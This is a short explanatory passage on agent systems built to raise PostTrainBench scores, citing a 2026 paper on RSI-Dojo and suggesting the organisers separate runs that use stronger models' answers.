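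By November 2026 several groups had built systems specifically to raise PostTrainBench scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one that organises the search for training data and another that guides the agent through planning, training and evaluation. These systems could help anyone who wants a small specialised model. The organisers could test whether agents can improve models without a stronger one to copy by banning the use of stronger models' answers, or by ranking runs that use them in a separate list.
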